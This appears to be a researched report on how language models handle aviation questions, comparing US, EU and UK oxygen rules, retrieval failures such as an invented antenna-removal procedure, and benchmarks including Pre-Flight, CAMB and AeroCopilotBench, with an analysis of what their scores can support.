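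Finally, a model can make up the source it cites. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026) cites research in which models specially trained for a technical field hallucinated on 15 to 25 percent of technical questions, sometimes by referring to regulations that do not exist. The paper reports this figure second-hand and does not name the models, so the figure can't be compared with the late-2026 results. An invented citation is easy to detect because anyone who looks up the section will find nothing there, but it is harder to detect a real citation to the wrong rule. The rules on oxygen are a good example.

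### Oxygen in private flying

At high altitude the air is too thin for people to think clearly, and small aeroplanes usually have no pressurised cabin. Suppose a private pilot asks a model, "When do we need oxygen?"

In the United States, section 91.211 of Title 14 sets the rules for supplemental oxygen. According to FAA's *Hypoxia* (2024), the required crew must use oxygen for any time beyond 30 minutes that they spend above 12,500 feet and up to 14,000 feet, and at all times above 14,000 feet. According to *FAR Decoded*, a guide from the flight school Angle of Attack, the pilot must provide passengers with oxygen above 15,000 feet, but they don't have to use it. These altitudes refer to the pressure in the cabin, which in an unpressurised aeroplane is close to the pressure outside.

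The EU rule, NCO.OP.190, starts instead with the pilot's judgement. The crew must use oxygen continuously whenever the pilot in command determines that a lack of it might impair them, and passengers must have it available when the lack might harm them. Fixed altitudes apply only if the pilot can't determine the effect. In that case, the crew must use oxygen for any period beyond 30 minutes between 10,000 and 13,000 feet, and everyone on board must use it above 13,000 feet.

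Britain kept the EU text, as shown in *NCO.OP.190 Use of supplemental oxygen* from the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator. But aircraft outside the main British certification rules, such as many vintage and home-built types, fall under a different article, *Demonstration and use of oxygen*, which sets fixed altitudes and doesn't begin with an appeal to judgement. Three example flights show how much the answers differ.

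| Time and cabin altitude | US private flight | EU private flight, if the pilot can't judge the effect | UK vintage or home-built aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes at 12,000 ft | No one must use it | Crew, beyond 30 minutes | Crew |
| 20 minutes at 13,500 ft | No one must use it | Everyone | Crew; recommended for passengers |
| 20 minutes at 15,500 ft | Crew; passengers must have it available | Everyone | Crew; recommended for passengers |

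Which column applies depends on more than the pilot's location. The US rule covers US-registered aircraft, according to the text in AOPA's *Oxygen Use in Aviation*, and the EU's private-flying rules also cover foreign-registered aircraft whose operators live in the EU. A US-registered aeroplane that a German resident keeps in Munich can come under both, and its pilot would need to satisfy the stricter one. To answer correctly, a model needs the registration, the kind of aircraft, the operator's residence, the altitude and the duration, and the pilot's question included none of these.

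Oxygen rules also depend on the kind of flight. US airline and charter crews in unpressurised aircraft must start using oxygen after 30 minutes above 10,000 feet, and use it all the time above 12,000. The FAA also encourages every pilot to use oxygen above 10,000 feet. A model that told a private pilot that US law required oxygen there would be presenting either that advice or the airline and charter rule as the law for private flights. That error would make the flight safer, but giving an EU pilot the less strict US altitudes for private flights would not.

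Summarizing the European oxygen rule as "10,000 feet for 30 minutes, 13,000 for everyone" looks right but omits the first half of the rule. EASA's guidance tells pilots to consider age, smoking, medication and the altitude at which a person lives, and warns that staying below the listed altitudes does not guarantee protection. An elderly smoker from the coast might need oxygen at 9,000 feet, and a model that answered "not below 10,000" would then be wrong about someone among those most at risk.

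A model can read its sources carefully and still make an error, because some of them are wrong or disagree. AOPA's *Guide to Oxygen Use* says all occupants "must use" oxygen above 15,000 feet, but the regulation requires only that passengers have it available. The FAA's 2024 brochure suggests oxygen above 6,000 feet at night, but the aviation lawyer Kathy Yodice, writing for AOPA, quotes FAA advice that gives 5,000. The origin of the EU rule is also unclear. EASA's page attributes the present wording to Regulation 2016/1119, while a pilot on a forum, in *Oxygen equipment getting refills refill hoses safety etc*, attributes a connected change to 2016/1199. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, and a model that copied it accurately would still cite the wrong regulation.

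### Where retrieval breaks

Retrieval should help with most of this, because a system that searches the current rules and manuals doesn't depend on how often a fact appeared in the training text. But an error at any step between the document and the answer can still make the answer wrong.

The operator first loads the documents. If an airline adds Revision 24 of the EU rules without removing Revision 23, a search will find pairs of almost identical passages, and their wording won't show which is in force. Each passage therefore needs labels for its revision, effective date and the aircraft it covers, so that software can exclude passages that don't apply. EASA makes labelling easier by publishing its rules in a machine-readable format as well as PDF, but scanned maintenance records have no such version. Loading can also damage tables. If a program extracts the text of EASA's visibility table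 without its layout, the values 550, 750, 1,000 and 1,200 appear in a row, with nothing to link each one to its type of lighting.

Most systems then split the text into short passages. If the split falls between the two halves of the EU oxygen rule, a search for "13,000 feet" will return only the fixed altitudes. They will look unconditional because the words that limit them refer to a paragraph the model never receives. Splitting can also separate a warning at the start of a maintenance procedure from the steps below it.

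Ha and colleagues avoided some of this damage by storing each page of the Cessna manual as an image, with its tables and diagrams intact. Their system compares the words of a question with regions of every page and returns the five closest pages. They tested it on 400 questions.

| Type of question | Right page ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 74% | 92% | 95% |
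| Diagrams | 47% | 76% | 84% |
| Cautions and safety notes | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| Specifications | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| Whole manual | 69% | 88% | 93% |

For about one question in fifteen, the right page did not reach the answering model. The system did worst on diagrams, which Ha and colleagues think is because a drawing contains few words to match. The system may also work less well in practice than these results suggest. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the questions from the manual, and although two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics checked them, many use the manual's own phrases, such as "the 0.25-inch notch location at the door low point". The system may find the right page less often when a mechanic uses a different word from the manufacturer's, such as "washer" instead of "spacer".

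Search also ranks passages by how similar they are to the question, whether or not they apply. The UK CAA's *CAT.IDE.A.240 Supplemental oxygen*, like the private-flying rule, covers oxygen in unpressurised aeroplanes above 10,000 feet, and it uses most of the same words. But it applies to commercial flights and requires an oxygen supply for the pilots for all the time above 10,000 feet. A system that has both rules can easily return the commercial one to a private pilot.

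Ha and colleagues describe a failed search for how to remove a VHF antenna, the aerial for the aircraft's voice radio. The procedure is on page 337 of the file, but the search returned page 338, which has only a drawing of the antenna, and four other pages. The answering model, GPT-4.1, wrote a five-step procedure from the drawings. It left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch, and began with disconnecting the cable, which comes last in the manual, after the screws. The answer cited the figures by number, which made it look well supported.

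The main result for the written answers, 87 percent, would not reveal such a failure because it measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer. When the system gave the correct torque for a pipe fitting, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, it scored 86.6 percent, slightly below average, presumably because it also referred to the table. A procedure that matched the manual word for word except for the master switch could score higher.

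NOTAMs allow a stricter measure, since each notice has separate fields, such as the runway and the times. *NOTAM-Evolve* (2025) counts an interpretation as correct only if every field and the format match exactly. Its system, which uses a small DeepSeek model with retrieved background information, averaged 76.2 percent. It did best on taxiways (86.8 percent) and runways (83.6 percent), and worst on lights (62.0 percent). Some of the failures were probably harmless formatting differences. Even so, the system got something wrong in about one runway notice in six, though the notice was in the model's input. Larger models from late 2026 might do much better, but these figures can't show by how much.

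The last step is the citation, which is supposed to let the reader check the answer. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) tested citations on 1,132 artificial requirements in the style of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Such requirements form chains in which a general requirement leads to a detailed one, and the detailed one leads to a test. In one design, the system searches for a few requirements and then follows their links to others. This retrieved so much material that only about 12 percent of what the model received belonged to the correct answer. GPT-5.4 filtered out much of the rest, but only 48 percent of the requirements it cited were correct.

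Answers were less faithful to the retrieved text when questions needed longer chains. An automated judge found 74 percent of answers faithful when the question needed one link, and 40 percent when it needed three or more. Aviation questions, such as whether an aeroplane with broken position lights may depart, often need several links.

The exact percentages deserve little trust, however, because the judge was also a language model. When Akarsu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the same answers twice on one day, its two sets of verdicts agreed 88 percent of the time. After eleven weeks, agreement was only 56 percent. GPT-4.1 agreed with its own earlier verdicts no more often than chance, and had become much more lenient. An airline that used an automated judge to monitor its assistant could see the score rise even if the answers had not changed.

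### Declining, quoting and calculating

Designers can limit these errors by having the system decline to answer, show the approved text unchanged, or leave some of the work to ordinary software. Each helps with different failures.

Declining to answer works when the system can detect that it lacks information. A well-calibrated model with a high confidence threshold would decline to give the frequency of an obscure airfield. It would probably still answer a question about oxygen requirements, because the US altitudes appear in many training materials and its confidence in them would be high. In that case it should ask where the aircraft is registered. A rule to decline when the search finds nothing similar would not have prevented the invented antenna procedure, because the search did find a page about the right antenna. A stricter rule that required each step in an answer to match a sentence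 on a retrieved page might have prevented it. Any such rule leaves more questions unanswered, and a mechanic who keeps getting "I don't know" may go back to working from memory.

Showing the approved text itself removes rewording errors. *SEBRAG* (2025) describes an aircraft maintenance system in which the model selects a passage from the source and a tool copies it out, so the model never writes the answer. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2025) describes a more conservative system for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO), which helps mechanics find the right task in a certified manual without changing the manual. The system found the right task more than 90 percent of the time and cut search time by over 95 percent, from minutes to seconds. The tests included ten licensed mechanics, who searched English manuals in both English and Korean.

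In the antenna case, this approach would have shown the mechanic a drawing with no instructions. The failure would have been obvious and easy to fix, since the procedure was one page back. Verbatim text can still mislead if it comes from an old revision or another aircraft's manual, or if it leaves out a condition. For example, quoting the fixed altitudes in the EU oxygen rule without the paragraph before them would give the same wrong impression as a bad summary, but would seem more authoritative. The display therefore needs to include the whole rule, its revision and the aircraft or operations it covers.

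Ordinary software is best for arithmetic and for facts that change by the hour. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be too limited for conversation, but it would suit many aviation questions, which are narrow. A program with the hours of the Melbourne works could compare them with the time and would always return 2,089 metres at 22:40. The language model would only have to identify the pilot's question as one about a runway and pass the airport, runway and time to the program.

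That division of work doesn't protect against wrong inputs. If a calculator had done the arithmetic with Air Canada's wrong conversion factor, the 767 would still have run out of fuel. So the program should store the conversion factors itself, rather than accept them from the model, and should take measurements with their units attached. Live data poses a similar problem if a language model extracts the hours from the text of a NOTAM, because the program inherits any errors the model makes. Reading the start and end times from the notice's coded fields would be safer.

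Software can apply some oxygen rules by itself, but others depend on the pilot's judgment. A few lines of code could apply the US rule for private flying exactly, given the cabin altitude and the time spent there. The same code could apply the EU's fixed altitudes, but only after someone had established that the pilot couldn't judge how the altitude would affect the people aboard. No database contains that information, so the system would have to show the pilot the full rule, with EASA's list of things to consider, and let the pilot decide.

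## What tests of aviation knowledge measure

An airline choosing a model would want to know how much aviation the model has already learned before adding manuals, search or other safeguards. Several groups have written tests for this, and *Pre-Flight* is the closest to daily airline and airport work. Brooker and Hughes intend it for business uses that are not critical to safety, such as drafting documents and training material or answering customers, and do not propose generative AI for safety-critical work. Many of the questions still concern safety, including fuelling, towing aircraft, emergencies and dispatchers' legal duties.

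Brooker has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded Airside Labs, which helps aviation businesses test AI, and a wide gap between models and experts gives those businesses a reason to pay for testing. But the questions are public, so anyone can run them and check the scores.

### Inside Pre-Flight

Brooker and a small group of practitioners wrote the 300 questions from airport ground operations manuals, ICAO Annexes, US regulations and general aviation material. Each question has four or five options, and only one counts as correct. The model gets one attempt at each, with no special instructions and no documents to search. Software compares the model's choice with the recorded answer, known as the key. No language model judges the answers, so the test avoids the drifting verdicts that Akarsu and colleagues found. But it measures only what a model remembers, and the same model might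 do much better with the right manual.

The questions fall into five unequal categories. The failure rates are averages over the 31 models in Brooker and Hughes' detailed analysis.

| Category | Questions | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airport ground operations | 152 | 22.7% |
| ICAO rules | 85 | 23.5% |
| US regulations | 51 | 53.0% |
| Aviation trivia | 8 | 30.2% |
| Complex ground scenarios | 4 | 33.9% |
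| All questions | 300 | 28.4% |

Brooker and Hughes have published two sample questions. One asks how alcohol affects the body. The right answer is that it has an adverse effect, especially at altitude. The other options are that black coffee cancels most of the effect, that small amounts improve judgment, and "no suitable option". Most people with no aviation training would get this question right.

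The other question looks much harder. An airport has to clear snow from four aircraft parking stands, one at a time, and each takes 20 minutes. Crews can clear a stand only after one aircraft leaves and before the next arrives. Only one of the 24 possible orders fits the times given, and a person would need a few minutes to find it. But the answer options include only two other orders, and both also appear in the question as examples of how to format an answer. One of them is listed with a total time of 5 hours 5 minutes, although the job takes 80 minutes. A model could therefore pick the right option without working out the schedule.

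The results of 29 June 2026 list 44 entries, some of them the same model on different hardware. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 82.7 percent, then GPT-5 with 80.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 79.0 percent each. A compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B reached 77.3 percent on two small local machines, which could interest an airline that doesn't want to send its data to a supplier. The lowest score, 25.3 percent for ALLaM 2 7B, is about what guessing would produce.

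In March 2025 the best of 13 models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 224 correct answers. GPT-5.5 got 24 more, fifteen months later.

The 82.7 percent record may be out of date, because the table leaves out Claude Fable 5, released earlier that month, and predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models would probably score higher, as they do on *AA-Omniscience*, but how much higher is unknown.

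### Hard questions and wrong keys

Questions on US regulations make up 17 percent of the test but account for nearly a third of the wrong answers. Brooker and Hughes suggest that models have seen more of the international material because the industry shares much of it openly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the US government also publishes its regulations free online.

Errors in the test account for some of the models' wrong answers. All 31 models missed the same nine questions, eight of them on US regulations. Brooker and Hughes checked the most-missed questions and found two with the wrong answer in the key. One asked for the definition of "operational control", and the other asked who must brief the captain on weather and on problems with airport or navigation facilities (the dispatcher). After they corrected the key, every model but one had both questions right.

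Brooker and Hughes suspect that a few more answer keys are wrong. One disputed question concerns the difference between a clearway and a stopway, two kinds of area beyond a runway's end. Another four questions refer to figures from an FAA exam booklet that the models never received. Brooker and Hughes kept these as extremely hard questions because a model might infer what the figure shows. But a person taking the exam would have the booklet, and a dispatcher who lacked a chart should find it. A model that sensibly declined to answer would get no credit.

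These defects don't account for most of the difficulty with US rules, however. If the eight US questions that every model missed were all excluded as faulty, the average failure rate on the remaining 43 would be about 44 percent ((0.53 × 51 − 8) ÷ 43). Excluding the four questions with missing figures as well would lower it to about 39 percent, still well above the 23.5 percent for ICAO rules. Defects could explain the rest of the gap only if more answer keys were wrong, among questions that some models got right.

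The test may still contain wrong answer keys, because Brooker and Hughes checked the answers only partially, and not every question had an independent second reviewer. They found the two errors by looking for questions on which many models gave the same answer, but not the one in the key, and they recommend this method. It is an easy way to choose what an expert should check first, but it can't find a wrong key that matches the models' usual answer. If the key recorded a common misconception as correct, models that shared it would score a point, and nobody would have a reason to check the question.

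Models can also agree on a wrong answer. The ninth question that all the models missed was about safety cones, and its key matches the manual, which requires only the tail cone. But a worker who followed the key at an airline that also requires wingtip cones would break that airline's rules. The question has one correct answer only for someone who knows that "mandatory" refers to that manual.

Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. The nine questions account for 9 of GPT-5.5's 52 errors. If a later model missed the same nine and scored 95 percent, they would account for 9 of its 15 errors, and a review of those errors might find more mistakes in the answer key than in the model's answers.

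### What the score can bear

GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 is seven questions. Treating the 300 questions as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of GPT-5.5's score is

√(0.827 × 0.173 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 78 to 87 percent, which includes GPT-5's score. Comparing the two models question by question would be a more sensitive test, since both answered the same set, but the totals alone can't establish which is better. (How many questions it would take to show that a model is reliable enough is a separate calculation.)

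The table also shows signs of this noise. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 77.0 and 75.7 percent, lower than the older GPT-5. Llama 4 Scout scored 71.7 percent on an earlier version of the questions and 74.3 percent on the current one, a slightly larger difference than the one between first and second place. An airline that chose between the leading models on these scores alone would be choosing largely by chance. The test does separate strong models from weak ones when the gap is as large as 15 points.

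The interval also applies only if a user's questions resemble the test's, and half of the test is about ground operations. The 31 models averaged 71.6 percent overall. Weighting the three large categories equally would lower the average to 66.9 percent, and on US regulations alone it was 47.0 percent. A US dispatcher's questions might be closer to those on US regulations. Brooker and Hughes don't report GPT-5.5's score for each category, but every model, including GPT-5.5, missed at least 8 of the 51 questions on US regulations.

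They also classify 60 percent of the questions as needing reasoning, such as a comparison or a calculation. Models failed 30.1 percent of these and 25.9 percent of the questions that needed only recall. If reasoning were the main obstacle, the difference would probably be larger. It may be small because many "reasoning" questions, like the one about snow, have answer options that reduce the reasoning needed.

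Lucky guesses also raise the score. If every question had four options, GPT-5.5 could have scored 248 by answering about 231 questions correctly without guessing and picking at random on the rest. It would have needed fewer than 231 if it could rule out some options. When a pilot asks a chatbot about runway 34, the chatbot has no list of four distances to choose from.

Models may also have seen the answers during training, and a model that memorised them could score well without knowing the rules. *Pre-Flight* has been in a public collection of AI tests since March 2025, and people had downloaded the questions 11,416 times by June 2026. Brooker and Hughes can't rule out memorisation, and they note that even small, older models do well. But one of those models, GPT-4o mini, scored 73.3 percent and dates from July 2024, eight months before the test joined the collection. It more likely learned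 from the source manuals, or from older exam questions that students share online. Learning from the manuals is legitimate, since the test is meant to measure knowledge of their contents.

The two questions with wrong answer keys also provide some evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised the key would have repeated its mistakes, but 30 of the 31 models gave the answers that fit the regulations. Two questions are too few to rule out memorisation of the other 298. A secret test would be better, and Brooker and Hughes are developing a harder, unreleased set of questions.

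The expert score of "around 95%" is the weakest number in the paper. It comes from visitors to a stand at Airspace World 2025, an air traffic management trade show, who volunteered to answer some of the questions. Brooker and Hughes call the figure informal and don't treat it as a validated baseline. People who expect to do badly at a quiz tend not to volunteer, and those who did may have had easier questions than the models. An air traffic controller also seems unlikely to get 95% on the full test, which includes 152 questions on ground handling and 51 on US rules. The 12-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the experts could therefore be too large. A proper comparison would give dispatchers, ramp staff and pilots the same 300 questions and report each group's score on the subjects it works with.

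### Other tests, other scores

*CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, covering aircraft maintenance. It includes 7,969 multiple-choice questions, most of them about particular aircraft. One asks where a certain power control component is located and offers four places on the aircraft. The component's location is an arbitrary fact, like a radio frequency.

A Qwen3-235B model released in July 2025 had the best overall score, 68.9 percent. It led Kimi K2 by three points, which is unlikely to be chance because the large number of questions keeps the standard error to about half a point. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one now.

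The differences in scores between aircraft should last longer. The Qwen model got 82.5 percent on the Airbus A320's mechanical systems but only 54.4 percent on those of the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. It also scored lower on each of the test's four less common aircraft than on any Boeing or Airbus set. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which predicts more errors on facts that few pages mention. Claude Opus 4 was an exception on the Gulfstream IV, where it scored above its average. Still, business jet operators who relied on a model's overall score could badly overestimate how much it knew about their fleets.

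Extra reasoning time didn't help much. The version of Qwen3-235B that answers immediately beat the version that reasons first, which scored 63.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that missing knowledge and confused concepts are to blame, and a model can't work out by reasoning facts such as where a manufacturer put a component.

*CAMB* also includes tasks without answer options. In one, models answered 202 technical questions in their own words, and GPT-4o gave each answer zero, one or two points. The same Qwen model scored highest, at 61.9. Claude Opus 4 scored 44.8, compared with 63.8 percent on multiple choice. The questions and scoring differ between the two tests, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the options help, but it is consistent with recognizing a correct answer being easier than producing one.

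Another task gave the model 50 real fault histories, each cut off at some point, and asked for up to five likely causes. In one history, a weather radar showed clouds in a clear sky, and mechanics replaced its control panel and transceiver before someone found burn marks where the antenna joins its drive unit. The best score on the task was 58.

A score can also mislead without a baseline. In one *CAMB* task, models judge whether a description matches a particular fault or entry in a troubleshooting manual. Three-quarters of the pairs in the dataset don't match, so a program that always answered "no" would score 75 percent. If the models were tested on the same mix, 8 of the 13 did worse than that program, including the Qwen model that led on multiple choice, which scored 62.9 percent.

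*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency procedures, includes a newer knowledge test of 1,200 four-option questions, which Claude wrote from FAA handbooks, US regulations and the Pilot's Operating Handbooks of two light aircraft. Six models scored between 74.4 and 89.2 percent, whereas *Pre-Flight*'s models averaged 47 percent on US regulations. The two tests suggest very different levels of knowledge of American rules, but they used different models, and handbooks may be easier than airline regulations. Language models may also do better on questions that a language model wrote. Yuan and colleagues guard against two common defects by storing the supporting passage with every question, which makes the key easier to check, and by spreading the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D, so that a model gains nothing by favouring one letter.

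They also list OpenAviation (2026) among the tests that rely mainly on static questions. It comes from a project to train an aviation assistant in a way that resembles pilot training. They judge that OpenAviation, *Pre-Flight*, *CAMB* and the engineering test AeroEngQA only partly meet the standard of having an authoritative source for each question.

*LLM Evaluation Based on Aerospace Manufacturing Expertise* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of aircraft manufacturing with questions that can have several correct options, and deducts three points for each wrong choice. The best model's accuracy was 50.75 percent. With four options, any number of which can be correct, there are 15 possible answers instead of four, so guessing rarely produces the full set. The result therefore doesn't show that models know less about manufacturing than about airport operations. The penalty for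 wrong choices brings the test closer to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

*AeroEngQA* (Silva, Marsh and colleagues, 2024) is a small test for aircraft designers. It compares three ways of using a model: asking it directly, putting reference text in the question, and retrieval. It judges the accuracy and simplicity of the answers qualitatively, so it has no score to compare with those of the other tests. Unlike *Pre-Flight*, it includes questions that have no answer in the material, and a model that never declines to answer would fail all of them.

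The FAA and MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation, have taken a different approach with the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE), announced in September 2025 (MITRE, 2025). ALUE is mainly a framework for running tests. According to MITRE's *ALUE* page, it covers multiple choice, summaries, retrieval and extracting answers from a text. It scores them with standard measures and with a language model as judge. The announcement gives no model scores. The main advantage for an airline is that it can load its own documents and questions and run everything on its own machines. It could test a model on the manuals its staff use, and the questions would stay out of future training data. MITRE also plans tasks in which a model must read a chart, or consult an aircraft's manual to find the right flap and thrust settings. Those tasks would be much closer to the Melbourne problem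 than any question in *Pre-Flight*.

| Test | Subject | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-Flight* | Ground operations, ICAO and US rules | One correct option | 82.7% (GPT-5.5, June 2026) |
| *CAMB* | Aircraft maintenance | One correct option; other tasks vary | 68.9% on multiple choice (Qwen3-235B, 2025) |
| Yuan and colleagues' knowledge test | Flying handbooks, US rules, two light aircraft | One correct option | 89.2% (best of six models, 2026) |
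| Liu and colleagues' test | Aerospace manufacturing | Several correct options, penalty for wrong ones | 50.75% (2025) |
| AeroEngQA | Aircraft design | Qualitative judgement | No overall score |
| ALUE | Whatever the user loads, plus supplied datasets | Standard measures and a model as judge | None in the announcement |

The best results range from 51 to 89 percent, and most of that spread could come from the choice of questions, the scoring rules and the age of the models. Averaging the results would therefore not give a meaningful measure of how well language models know aviation.

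### Pass marks and licences

People who work in aviation also take multiple-choice exams, and they can pass with scores well below 95 percent. The FAA's pass mark is 70 percent on written tests for pilots, dispatchers and mechanics. In the EU, the pilot-licensing rule FCL.025 requires 75 percent of the marks in each paper, with no deduction for wrong answers. About seven in ten entries in the *Pre-Flight* table reached 70 percent, and a quarter reached 75 percent.

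The comparison makes the models look better than they should. *Pre-Flight* isn't a licensing exam, and nobody has matched its difficulty to one. The EU also marks each subject separately, so a good result in meteorology can't make up for a poor one in air law. If *Pre-Flight* were marked that way, the average model would narrowly pass in ground operations (77.3 percent) and ICAO rules (76.5 percent) but fail badly in US regulations (47.0 percent).

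A pass mark of 70 percent is tolerable for new pilots, even though it allows three wrong answers in ten, because the exam is an early step. In the United States, a private pilot's test report lists the subjects of the missed questions. An instructor must go over them and certify that the applicant now knows them, and the examiner can ask about them again in person before the flight test. A benchmark produces a similar list of errors, but the user of a finished model usually can't teach it the missing rule and check the result. The user can supply the rule through retrieval, but the retrieval then needs its own test.

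Pilots need more than a written exam to be licensed. Each US pilot certificate requires both a knowledge exam and a practical flight exam, according to EBSCO's overview of pilot training. A private pilot also needs at least 40 hours of flying, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. An airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours, and a more experienced colleague then supervises the pilot's early flights for the airline. Mechanics must have practical experience or training at an approved school, and must pass oral and practical tests. Dispatchers also take a practical test.

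Checks continue after a pilot is licensed. A US private pilot must complete a review with an instructor every two years to keep flying as pilot in command, and airline pilots return to the simulator at least once a year. A pilot's knowledge usually changes slowly between checks, but a supplier can replace a model overnight, and GPT-5.5's score of 82.7 percent would not apply to its successor.

Examiners require a flight test because someone can know a procedure and still carry it out badly. The same seems to be true of models. When Yuan and colleagues had their six models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, the models ranked differently than they had on the knowledge test.

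## From answering questions to carrying out procedures

Yuan and colleagues built their simulated cockpit to test whether a model can handle an emergency, not only answer questions about one. *AeroCopilotBench* uses two light aircraft. The Cessna 172S has one engine and fixed landing gear. The Piper PA-44-180 has two engines, retractable gear and propellers that the pilot can "feather", or turn edge-on to the airflow, when an engine stops.

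The model acts as the second pilot, reading the instruments and working the switches and levers, while a captain handles the flight controls and chooses where to land. The captain gives one instruction at the start and then takes no further part.

Results such as those in *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) support keeping the flying away from the model. *PilotBench* tested 41 language models on 708 stretches of recorded flight, cut from 31 circuits in one light aircraft and 22 training flights in another. Each model received recent flight data and predicted the aircraft's next position and attitude (its pitch and bank). A smaller comparison with conventional forecasting software used an error measure that combines several quantities and so has no simple unit. The best forecaster had an average error of 7.01, while versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B had errors between 11.28 and 13.59.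 The language models did worst in climbs and approaches, when height, speed and settings all change together. These models date from about 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Conventional forecasters can't follow instructions in words, so Wu and colleagues suggest using a language model to interpret the instruction and a forecaster to do the calculation.

### Restarting a simulated engine

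In one group of tasks, the Cessna's engine has stopped in flight. Cessna's handbook gives seven steps for restarting it:

1. Fly at 68 knots, the best gliding speed.
2. Open the fuel shutoff valve.
3. Set the fuel selector to draw from both tanks.
4. Turn on the fuel pump.
5. If the engine has not restarted, set the fuel mixture to rich.
6. Set the ignition switch to "both", or to "start" if the propeller has stopped turning.
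7. Turn the fuel pump off, unless the fuel flow then drops to zero.

The model can list the aircraft's components, read an instrument, change a setting or end the run. It can also look up weather, NOTAMs, performance data and regulations. It can't set the engine to "running" directly. The simulator restarts the engine only when the fuel and ignition controls meet the right conditions, which may include an earlier step, such as turning on the pump. The ten versions of the task start with different fuel and ignition settings, and with the propeller either turning or stopped.

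Each task has a list of goals that the aircraft must meet at the end. Some are critical, and in this case they presumably include a running engine. Others concern the final position of the controls. A model that restarted the engine but did not set the pump correctly could meet every critical goal and still fail the task.

Safety constraints apply throughout the run. In the restart task, the model must set the gliding speed among its first few actions and must not switch off the main electrical power before a landing is certain. If it breaks a constraint, the simulator carries out the action without warning and records the violation. Correcting the setting later doesn't remove the violation.

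The full test has 73 tasks based on 12 kinds of emergency. Its 259 safety constraints apply 40 different rules, many of them in more than one task. Yuan and colleagues traced each rule to a passage in the pilot's operating handbook for the aircraft. They also checked that a program that did nothing scored zero on every task, and that a reference solution met every goal without violating any constraints.

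A run counts as a safety-gated success only if the model meets every goal and breaks no safety constraint. Twelve models attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. A second measure, pass^3, is the share of tasks on which all three of a model's runs succeeded.

### What the models got done

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest safety-gated success rate, 72.6 percent, and a pass^3 of 53.4 percent. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 12.3 percent of its runs. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the best result available by late 2026 could be higher.

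Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 (66.6 percent) reached every critical goal but left other required steps undone. Another 516 missed a critical goal, and 20 met all the goals but broke a safety constraint. A forgotten pump switch and an engine that never restarted count equally as failures in the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5 percent on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit once the model has met the critical goals. An airline would need to know which steps the model left out to judge which measure better reflects the danger.

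The six models that had scored between 74.4 and 89.2 percent on the knowledge test succeeded in only 12.3 to 58.9 percent of their cockpit runs. Qwen3.5-397B knew about as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the first measure, but succeeded in 18.7 percent of its runs compared with DeepSeek's 46.1 percent. (GPT-5.6 Sol did not take the knowledge test.)

Part of the wider spread arises because errors compound over the steps of a procedure. If a model had a 90 percent chance of getting each of seven steps right, and the steps were independent, it would complete all seven about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). At 80 percent per step, it would complete them about 21 percent of the time. A ten-point difference on single facts would therefore become a 27-point difference on the whole procedure. But real steps aren't independent, and the knowledge test offers four answer options that aren't available in the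 cockpit.

The overall success rate also hides large differences between emergencies. These are the success rates of the three best models on seven of the twelve kinds:

| Emergency | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.7-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna: engine restart in flight | 10 | 73% | 100% | 97% |
| Cessna: emergency landing without power | 8 | 92% | 25% | 25% |
| Cessna: electrical fire | 10 | 47% | 0% | 0% |
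| Cessna: high or low voltage | 4 | 42% | 25% | 42% |
| Piper: engine failure and shutdown in flight | 12 | 97% | 86% | 100% |
| Piper: engine fire | 4 | 8% | 67% | 8% |
| Piper: alternator failure | 5 | 93% | 80% | 100% |

The best model overall did worse than the other two at restarting the Cessna's engine, and put out the Piper's engine fire correctly in only one of twelve runs. The overall score also depends on how many tasks each kind of emergency has. If all twelve kinds of emergency counted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol's score would fall from 72.6 to 65.6 percent.

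### The same task, three times

If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same chance of success on every task, and its runs were independent, it would succeed three times in a row on about 38 percent of tasks (0.726³). It actually did so on 53.4 percent (its pass^3), which means its failures cluster in particular tasks. The other models show the same pattern.

| Model | Success in a single run | All three runs, if every task had equal odds | All three runs, actual |
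|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 38% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 21% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 20% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 10% | 28.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 39 tasks. On the other 34, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs, or 41 percent. An operator might avoid using the model for those 34, but three successes are limited evidence that it is reliable on the other 39. A model with an 80 percent chance of success on a task would still pass three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes fail on some of those 39 tasks.

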